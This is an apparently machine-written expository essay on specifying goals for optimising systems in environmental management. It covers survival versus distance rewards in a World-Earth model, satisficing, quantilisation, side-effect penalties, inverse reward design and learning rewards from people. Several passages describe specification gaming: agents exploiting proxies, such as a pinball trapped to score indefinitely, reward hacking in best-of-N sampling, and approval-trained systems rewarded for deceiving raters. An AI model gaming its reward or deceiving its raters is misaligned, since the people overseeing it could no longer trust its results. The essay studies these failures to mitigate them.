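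The argument is strong for the ozone layer and a stable climate, because no technology could replace them on a global scale. It is weaker for many local services. A treatment plant can clean water that a marsh used to clean, and synthetic fertiliser has replaced scarce natural sources of nitrogen, although it also helped push nutrient flows past their boundary. Strong sustainability therefore supports strict limits for fairly few functions. Applying it to every ecosystem would lead to the extreme choices that lexical priority produces.

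### A model world with two limits

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained agents to keep a very simple model of the world within two limits. The model comes from Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, and has three variables:

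- A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes.
- Y is the world's yearly economic output, in dollars.
- S is knowledge of how to produce renewable energy. The model measures it by past production, in gigajoules.

They change over time, measured in years, as follows:

dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (0.03 − 0.0000857 × A) × Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E is yearly carbon emissions and R is yearly renewable energy production. Oceans, plants and soils remove a fiftieth of the excess carbon each year. Output grows by 3 per cent a year minus climate damage, which cancels the growth completely when A reaches 350. Knowledge builds up as people produce renewable energy, and fades over about 50 years. Demand for energy is proportional to output, and fossil fuels supply this share of it:

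1 / (1 + (S / 4 trillion)²)

The agents had to keep A below 345, equivalent to about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and Y above $40 trillion a year, roughly the world's output in 2000. The output minimum is a "social foundation", which the economist Kate Raworth proposed adding to the planetary boundaries.

A starts at 240, Y at $70 trillion and S at 0.5 trillion. Fossil fuels then supply more than 98 per cent of energy and emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while natural processes remove about 5 billion. At that rate, A reaches its limit in about 20 years. Kittel and colleagues set the limit at the looser end of the uncertainty zone. If they had set it at 350 parts per million, A would have exceeded it from the start.

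At each step, an agent could halve the economy's basic growth rate, use taxes and subsidies to make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both, or do neither. It learned over up to 10,000 runs, each starting near the present state of the world. A run ended early if the world crossed a limit or settled into a steady state.

### Shelter and backwaters

Strnad and colleagues tried two rewards. The survival reward was 1 for each step within both limits and 0 otherwise. The distance reward increased with the world's distance from the limits, measured in units of its starting distance from them (105 billion tonnes of carbon and $30 trillion of output).

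After enough training, agents with the distance reward always steered the world towards a renewable economy, where excess carbon falls towards zero while output and knowledge keep growing. Renewable energy becomes so cheap that the world stays within both limits without any policy. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) call this a "shelter" in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*.

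With the survival reward, some agents reached the shelter, but others reached a fossil-fuelled economy just inside the limits, with no renewable knowledge left. Kittel and colleagues call this region the "backwaters". An agent there can keep the world within the limits only by managing it for ever, and it can no longer reach the shelter, where no management is needed.

The backwaters are unattractive under the model's equations. To hold the economy steady there, the agent must keep the basic growth rate between about 2.5 and 2.95 per cent. A higher rate pushes carbon past its limit, and a lower one lets output fall below its minimum. Climate damage cancels all of this growth, so output stays between $40 trillion and $48 trillion, at least 30 per cent less than at the start.

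The survival reward doesn't distinguish this state from the shelter. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Strnad and colleagues used, staying within the limits for ever gives a total reward of 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + …, or 25, in either place. The agents that ended up in the backwaters had therefore found an optimal policy. People would presumably prefer a richer world that didn't need permanent management, but neither limit reflected that preference. A constraint can leave out something important, just as a quantity to be maximized can.

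The exact position of a limit can also matter a great deal. Without any policy, the fossil economy settles with A at 350, only 5 above the limit, and output at $48 trillion. If the limit had been 355, this state would have met both limits without management, so it would have counted as a shelter.

The distance reward kept the agent out of the backwaters, but only by giving it a quantity to maximise again. This reward encourages unlimited growth in output and puts carbon and income on a common scale, which the limits were supposed to make unnecessary. A designer could instead add a third requirement, that the world must reach a state where the limits hold without further policy. This would rule out the backwaters without rewarding unlimited growth.

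The state the agents reached depended on timing. They had to start by both slowing growth and supporting renewable energy, then stop slowing growth before output fell too low. If S was high enough when they stopped, the world moved to the shelter; otherwise it moved to the backwaters. Kittel and colleagues had found no route from the present state to the shelter that stayed within the limits. Their method divides the states into a grid and can miss some routes, which may explain why the agents found one.

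In a second model with seven variables, some agents stopped managing the world between years 20 and 60. Nothing went wrong at first, but carbon crossed its limit after year 100. A limit gives little warning when it is crossed decades after the cause. The agents learned to act earlier only after repeating the same period many more times, which a real government can't do.

### Satisficing

A designer can also limit how hard a system optimises. Marklund and colleagues showed that mild optimisation of a flawed proxy can do some good, but not how to find the right amount. The oldest proposal is satisficing, a word that the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficer with a proxy score U and a threshold τ (tau) may choose any action a for which:

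U(a) ≥ τ

Suppose a program has to keep at least 20 tonnes of phosphorus a year out of a lake. Planting strips of trees along the streams would keep out 22 tonnes, improving the sewage works 25, and closing every farm in the valley 60. A maximiser would close the farms, but a satisficer would not have to, because all three plans meet the target. However, the satisficer might plant the trees even if improving the sewage works would keep out more phosphorus for the same money.

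But a satisficer might also close the farms, because that plan passes the threshold too. Its choice depends on how it searches, so the search method is effectively part of the objective, whether or not the designer realises it. A program that starts with small changes to current practice will probably stop at the trees, while one that picks at random from all the plans that pass may choose something drastic.

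Requiring near-certainty makes this worse. If the chance of reaching 20 tonnes is 80 per cent from the trees, 95 per cent from the sewage works and 99.9 per cent from closing the farms, a program that must have at least a 99 per cent chance of success can only close the farms. A modest target can therefore lead to an extreme plan. The survival reward had a similar weakness, because it treated everything inside the limits as equally good.

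### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as a way to stay closer to what people ordinarily do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary practice. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its ordinary probability. For actions inside the best fraction, the new probability is:

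Q(a) = D(a) / q

Actions outside it have a probability of zero. (An action on the borderline counts in part.)

In the earlier example of mild and strong optimisation, almost all of the 1,000 plans were mediocre (true value 0.4) or good (0.6), but the plan with the highest proxy score was worthless.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
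| 50% | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Quantilising makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary practice, so the expected harm can't be more than 1/q times the ordinary level. If an ordinary dam operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a flood, a program that quantilises over whole yearly plans with q at 10 per cent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. This holds even if the proxy ignores floods. But the program can't use a plan that people would never have tried, even if that plan is much better.

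The bound can become very weak when the program chooses separately each day. With q at 10 per cent, a particular three-day sequence of actions could become 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary practice, so quantilising over whole plans is safer. The program also needs an accurate model of ordinary practice. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantiliser as an open problem.

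*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a guarantee about total performance also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Without that limit, a few excellent but underrated actions could make ordinary practice look acceptable on average, and the quantiliser might discard them. In that case, imitating people without any selection has the better guarantee.

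Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people's play as the base distribution. Ordinary optimisers exploited the proxy in all three. One, rewarded for making a one-legged robot lean forward, made it fall over. Another trapped a pinball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than these optimisers in every task. They did clearly better than plain imitation only with the robot, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of recordings. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it didn't predict where the method would help most.

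More recent work on language models uses a related method, best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as before, so N corresponds to 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking in this method, calculates that if answer quality is normally distributed, the gain from even a perfect score grows no faster than √(2 log N). Going from 10 answers to 1,000 roughly doubles the possible gain, from about 1.5 standard deviations to about 3.2, but raises the limit on expected harm a hundredfold. The paper proposes pessimistic selection, which marks down answers whose quality is uncertain.

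*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model on how each answer ranks among the original model's answers instead of on its raw score. At one setting, training favours only the top 5 per cent of answers, and at a stricter one, only the top 1 per cent. Ranking should help with heavy-tailed errors, because an answer with an absurdly high score counts for no more than any other top-ranked answer. The paper presents a training method and does not test whether quantilisation makes a system safe.

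Quantilisation also fails when ordinary practice is already harmful. Suppose skippers in a fishery routinely catch more than the stock can replace. A program that ranks their fishing plans by the size of the catch and copies the top tenth will copy the worst overfishing. The bound still limits damage to ten times the ordinary level, but that does not protect the stock if the ordinary level is enough to destroy it.

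### Aspiration-based agents

The controllers that hold global temperature at a set point have a target instead of a maximum, but they are still designed to minimize the error. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the target with a range of acceptable results. Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the shelter and backwaters.

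The designer chooses several quantities to measure and a set 𝓔 of acceptable totals, which Dima and colleagues call the aspiration set. The agent then needs a policy π whose expected totals fall within it:

V(π) ∈ 𝓔

In their example, somebody wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. If o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the total cost in euros, the set contains every combination with o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. The agent gains nothing by buying an eleventh piece of fruit or finding a lower price.

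Before acting, the program works backwards from the possible endings to estimate which totals it can still achieve from each state. After each action it sets a new aspiration for the state it has reached, so that the expected totals still fall within the original set. Many actions usually remain acceptable, so the program can use safety criteria to choose among them. It can, for instance, avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, or stay close to a default policy learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these criteria too, and suggest making safer actions more likely without always choosing the one with the best safety score.

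This removes the pressure to push any measured quantity to an extreme, and the method is guaranteed to meet the aspiration on average if the model is right and the aspiration is achievable. But suppose a dam should release between 45 and 55 units of water, and its gates can release only 20 or 100. If the agent releases 20 with a probability of 62.5 per cent and 100 otherwise, the average is 50. The agent meets its aspiration, but the river gets either a drought or a flood. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total vary less, though that can't help when the gates have only two settings. A designer can also limit the probability of particular events, such as allowing at most a 1 per cent chance of a flood. The program would then find that no policy for this dam meets both requirements.

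The designer still has to choose the quantities and their ranges, and only the general safety criteria protect anything left out. The method also requires a complete model with a finite number of states, none of which can occur twice in a run. Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets achievable aspirations and estimate how much computing it needs, but don't test whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

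### Penalties for side effects

Another approach keeps the maximand and subtracts a penalty for changing anything else. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's score for action a in state s is:

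R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

R is the ordinary reward, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after the action. An action that destroys options lowers these values, and one that gives the agent more power over its surroundings raises them. The penalty, scaled by λ, applies in both cases because either can be dangerous.

Suppose a robot has to build a track through a wood. The direct route earns 10 points and changes the auxiliary values by 8 on average, because it drains a pond. A detour earns 8 points and changes them by 1. The best choice depends on λ:

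| λ | Direct route | Detour | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −70 | −2 | 0 |

At 0.5 the robot spares the pond, even though its reward includes nothing about ponds. With a smaller penalty it drains the pond, and with a much larger one it never builds the track. The method also depends on the auxiliary goals, since draining the pond incurs no penalty if it affects none of them. In a later test in SafeLife, a simulated world of growing and changing patterns, Turner and colleagues found that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects while the agents still did their tasks. That is encouraging, but SafeLife is far simpler than a real wood.

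The penalty measures change from a baseline, in this case doing nothing, which is a problem when conditions are already getting worse. Suppose a stock of 60,000 tonnes of fish will fall to 40,000 if nobody acts, and a program could keep it at 60,000. If an auxiliary goal depends on the fish, the program is penalised for saving them, because it has changed what would have happened. Using today's stock as the baseline removes that penalty, but would also penalise a program for letting a depleted stock recover.

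A designer could instead use the size of the stock before industrial fishing, if it is known. Daniel Pauly, the fisheries scientist who defended maximum sustainable yield as a limit, warned in 1995 of "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists tends to treat the stocks it first saw as normal. The planetary boundaries avoid this problem by using the Holocene as their reference, but a program with the same baseline would have to make very large changes before its penalty disappeared.

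## Learning the objective from people

With limits, targets and penalties, the designer writes down something that the machine then treats as final. Another proposal is to make the machine uncertain about the objective and have it learn the objective from people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes up Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine. It proposes putting in no specific purpose and instead designing machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

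### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the designer's formula as evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Because Alice never considered lava, her formula gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that optimizes the formula as written may drive through it.

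The method assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the situations they have in mind. If V is the true value of the behaviour that a formula produces in those situations, the probability of choosing that formula is proportional to e^(β × V), where β reflects how good the designer is at choosing. The robot then infers which true rewards would have made Alice's formula a sensible choice. Her maps contained no lava, so formulas that punished, ignored or rewarded lava would all have produced the same behaviour on them, and her choice of formula is no evidence about whether lava is good or bad.

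Being uncertain isn't enough to make the robot careful. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 7 steps. The robot considers three values for the lava square equally likely:

| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −7 |
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
| +10 | +6 | −7 |
| Average | −4 | −7 |
| Worst case | −14 | −7 |

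A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, as it would if it were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case, which favours the detour. In simulation, it avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that followed the formula literally. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed gave different readings for a new kind of terrain, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

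Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. It would go around the unfamiliar square even if the square held a pot of gold. This could be a serious problem in environmental management, because a warming climate keeps producing conditions that designers never tested. A reservoir controller that avoided everything unfamiliar might have no acceptable action in a record drought.

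The method also can't recover a true reward that isn't among the possibilities it considers, and its model of designers' mistakes is simple. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward needn't be one of the formulas available to the designer, which helps when those formulas are too simple. But the robot still needs a suitable range of candidates for the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

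### When a question is worth asking

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the person and the robot as players in a game who share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. In the 2016 paper's example, the robot makes office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and it initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

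Without more information, 90 paperclips are worth 45 on average, and so are 90 staples. Fifty of each are always worth 50, so the robot makes those. If the robot can first ask which item the person prefers, and the answer is paperclips, θ averages 0.75 and 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 on average. The calculation for staples is the same. The question raises the expected reward by 17.5, so it is worth asking if asking reduces the reward by less than that. Knowing θ exactly would raise the expected reward only to about 67.8, so a second question could add at most about 0.3.

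A robot that started out certain about θ would calculate that it had nothing to gain from asking, even if it was wrong. If a robot is unsure whether its plan is good, a person reaching for the off switch is useful evidence that it isn't, which gives the robot a reason to stop that it would not have if it were certain of its objective.

In the original example, the person communicates by making two items while the robot watches. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, assumes that people act as they would if no robot were learning from them. But someone with θ at 0.49 should make one of each item instead of two staples. The person gives up 0.02 points, and the robot then makes 50 of each item, worth 50 points, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have a reason to teach, and its learning method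 needs to account for this. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 different rewards, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones.

These games quickly become hard to solve, and for years researchers tested them with only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The assistant can't see the design and must infer it from the player's actions. A simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of a house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the player needed 158 actions and the pair completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built walls too tall and a player broke one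 block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

This is good evidence that learning an unknown goal can work on a large scale. But the players had a complete design, and every block was right or wrong as soon as somebody placed it. People deciding how to manage a river basin may not have settled what they want, and the results of a decision can take years to appear.

### What the machine assumes about people

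The main objection is that inferring a goal from behaviour requires a model of how people act, and the model may be wrong. Suppose a program watches a skipper to learn how much he values future catches, and assumes that fish left in the sea will still be there next year. On that assumption, a skipper who cares about the future would fish hard in 10 per cent of seasons, and one who doesn't would do so in 90 per cent. If the program starts by treating the two as equally likely, one season of hard fishing raises the probability that the skipper doesn't care to 90 per cent. A second raises it to nearly 99 per cent.

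In fact, rival boats take whatever the skipper leaves, so he would fish hard 90 per cent of the time whether he valued the future a lot or a little. His behaviour therefore doesn't show how much he values it. More observation only increases the program's confidence in its conclusion, which gives it less reason to ask him.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a machine is wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the machine learns something close to the opposite of what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that people's biases do less harm than a machine's failure to account for them. For example, a machine can learn a good deal from a short-sighted person if it knows they are short-sighted, but it makes serious errors if it assumes they are nearly rational.

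Hong and Bhatia (2022) give the strongest version of the objection in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, where they prove that tiny biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward if the biases take a particular form. They also give a reply, showing that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. Tests with simulated and human data supported the theory.

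The reply gives a good reason to pursue better models of people, but a designer still can't use it to estimate the remaining error in a particular case. The skipper's program could reduce the risk by considering several explanations for his behaviour, including competition from other boats. It would then stay uncertain for longer and have a reason to ask him.

### Human feedback in conservation planning

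Conservation planners have begun to consider learning from people too. *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs* (Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli, November 2025) proposed adding human feedback to CAPTAIN, the program that chooses nature reserves. An expanded version, *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues), followed in August 2026. CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people would comment on the plan, and the program would turn their comments into a reward and optimise again. A factor α sets the weight of this human reward relative to the biological targets.

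The program would handle three kinds of comment differently:

- When people choose between two plans, a Bradley-Terry model gives each plan a score, so that the difference between the scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent choosing the higher-scoring plan.
- When people mark places on a map, such as hunting grounds or sacred sites, the program spreads each mark into a surface of rewards or penalties over the surrounding land.
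- When people write or speak, a language model converts their words into a list of numbers meant to capture their preferences.

Each conversion can lose important information. If 90 people slightly prefer a plan for its scenery and 10 would lose their grazing land under it, the first method gives the plan a lead of about 2.2. It would give the same lead if the 10 hardly cared. If a villager asks planners not to close a path before the harvest, a penalty on a map can't represent the timing.

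The second version differs mainly in how it handles disagreement. Silvestro and colleagues warn of "elite capture", in which the most vocal or digitally skilled people dominate the learned reward. They consider giving vulnerable groups more weight, but reject a weighted average because it can produce a compromise that suits nobody. Instead, they would choose the plan under which the worst-served group does best.

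Suppose fishers, farmers and a forest community score one plan 9, 9 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first plan has the higher average, and the forest community would need more than 57 per cent of the total weight for the second to win. The new rule picks the second plan. But it requires scores that mean the same thing for each group, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply. One group could also decide the outcome for everyone, as one region could under the worst-region reward for aerosol injection. Silvestro and colleagues recognise that some conflicts will have no solution acceptable to everyone, and suggest that the program then offer several plans for people to discuss.

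Neither version reports a test. Silvestro and colleagues propose having language models play local officials and residents before involving communities, to find out how much feedback it takes to change a plan and how the program handles contradictions. They insist that this can't replace consulting real people, partly because language models' training data contain little indigenous knowledge. They also note that people's opinions depend on what they are offered in return, such as a share of tourism revenue. A reward learned earlier could therefore be out of date once such an offer is made.

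### Who can contest the reward

People give feedback on a finished plan after somebody has decided what the plan can contain. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) argues that people shape which policies are possible when they define the states, actions and reward. A fishery agent might observe one stock or a whole ecosystem, and it might set yearly quotas or close different areas at different times. If it can only set quotas, fishers who would prefer a seasonal closure can't teach it to choose one through feedback.

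Chapman and colleagues are particularly concerned about private companies. A government that relies on a company's software may keep the final say but lose some of its power to define the problem. It is also unclear who is responsible if an agent's advice leads to the collapse of a fish stock. A negligence claim would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the developer could reply that the agent learned the policy itself. Public feedback might make responsibility even less clear, since the developer could also blame the people who gave it.

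They recommend involving communities in defining the problem, letting affected people audit the algorithm, publishing the code and training records, and having lawyers work out who is accountable. The proposal for CAPTAIN includes some of these measures. Silvestro and Goria are affiliated with a company, Captain Technologies, but the software would be open source and communities could run it offline, with conservation charities and similar groups as neutral facilitators. The process would repeat until the plan is "satisfactory", though the proposal doesn't specify who decides that or how an outvoted group could appeal.

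### Learned rewards are still proxies

A reward learned from people can be hacked like any other. Marklund and colleagues say their theorem about proxies covers rewards trained on human feedback or derived from written principles. A choice between two plans gives at most one bit of information about what people want, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million choices in the earlier example, where a safe proxy needed 2.3 million bits. If their values fell into a few broad groups, a handful of choices might be enough.

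Laidlaw and colleagues note that learning from approval can also reward a system for deceiving people, who can be fooled into rating unhelpful actions highly. An assistance game removes this incentive in theory by scoring the system on the person's actual goal instead of the rating, but the system still has to estimate that goal from what people do and say.

Even honest, careful feedback can mislead an AI system if people are wrong about the consequences of what they ask for. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, and so would accept only rewards that make the agent press the unsafe one.

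The example works because the agent can't act once it reaches either state, so in this model the reward can depend only on which switch it presses. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, an agent that knew what the switches did would press the right one. This seems to favour rewarding results, but people may interfere with such an agent. Suppose a river manager wants more young salmon and wrongly believes that water releases help them in spring and harm them in autumn. A controller rewarded for increasing the number of young salmon would release water in autumn. The manager would think this was a mistake and correct it, and a controller that learned from corrections would switch to spring.

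Mechergui and Sreedharan's method infers what the person expects to happen. Their program works out which states every optimal plan would visit, and which none would, if the world were as the person believes. It then looks for a plan that meets all these possible expectations in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks the person whether it needs to reach or avoid particular states. In small grid worlds of up to 144 squares, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which couldn't ask questions, violated between about one and six. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers gave it the person's exact beliefs about the world and the simulated person always answered correctly.

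### Learning while the system runs

Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only rewards fixed in advance. They give three reasons to expect better results from an agent that keeps learning what people want. Designers can respond to the agent's behavior, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may find evidence of people's wishes in its environment.

The second reason could greatly reduce how much people have to specify. In the earlier example, designers had to describe about a million safe outcomes because they didn't know which ones the agent could reach. An agent that knows which outcomes it can reach can ask people about only those. If one in a hundred of them is safe, it should find a safe one after about a hundred questions, provided people can judge an outcome from a description.

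But Marklund and colleagues don't claim that continued learning would prevent a catastrophe, and they leave the question of when it would to future work. One difficulty is that corrections may come too late if the system changes the world faster than people can respond, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on regular updates suggests. Continued learning therefore works best alongside limits on how much the system can change between rounds of feedback.

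### Goals given in words

Many people now give an AI agent its goal by writing a few sentences. Companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents can set priorities, give reasons, and specify when a model should refuse or ask.

Stating an objective in words solves part of the problem of omission, because readers interpret words in context. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to the way people take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Likewise, a language model told to cut a building's electricity use without making anyone uncomfortable can infer that a clinic needs more care than an empty lobby, even though the instruction mentions neither.

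Written goals don't settle how much one thing is worth in terms of another. The engineers on the chiller trials struggled to get anyone to put a price on half a degree of extra warmth. If the instruction is to keep people comfortable "where reasonable", the model still has to choose a temperature, and its choice implies a price that nobody has stated or checked. If the model passes the goal to a conventional optimiser, it also has to turn the words into numbers, and any mistake in doing so is an ordinary misspecification.

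A published specification lets outsiders read the intended rules and object to them, which partly provides the openness that Chapman and colleagues want. But publishing the rules doesn't ensure that a trained model follows them. Developers have to rely on another proxy, a score of how well the model's behaviour matches the text.

Instructions in words can include the reason for a request, which a reward for an action leaves out. If the river manager writes "release water in spring so that more young salmon survive", but a spring release won't have that effect, a model that knows the river can recognize the problem and ask whether the spring release or the salmon's survival matters more. Whether it asks depends on its training. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training a model to produce single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking clarifying questions.
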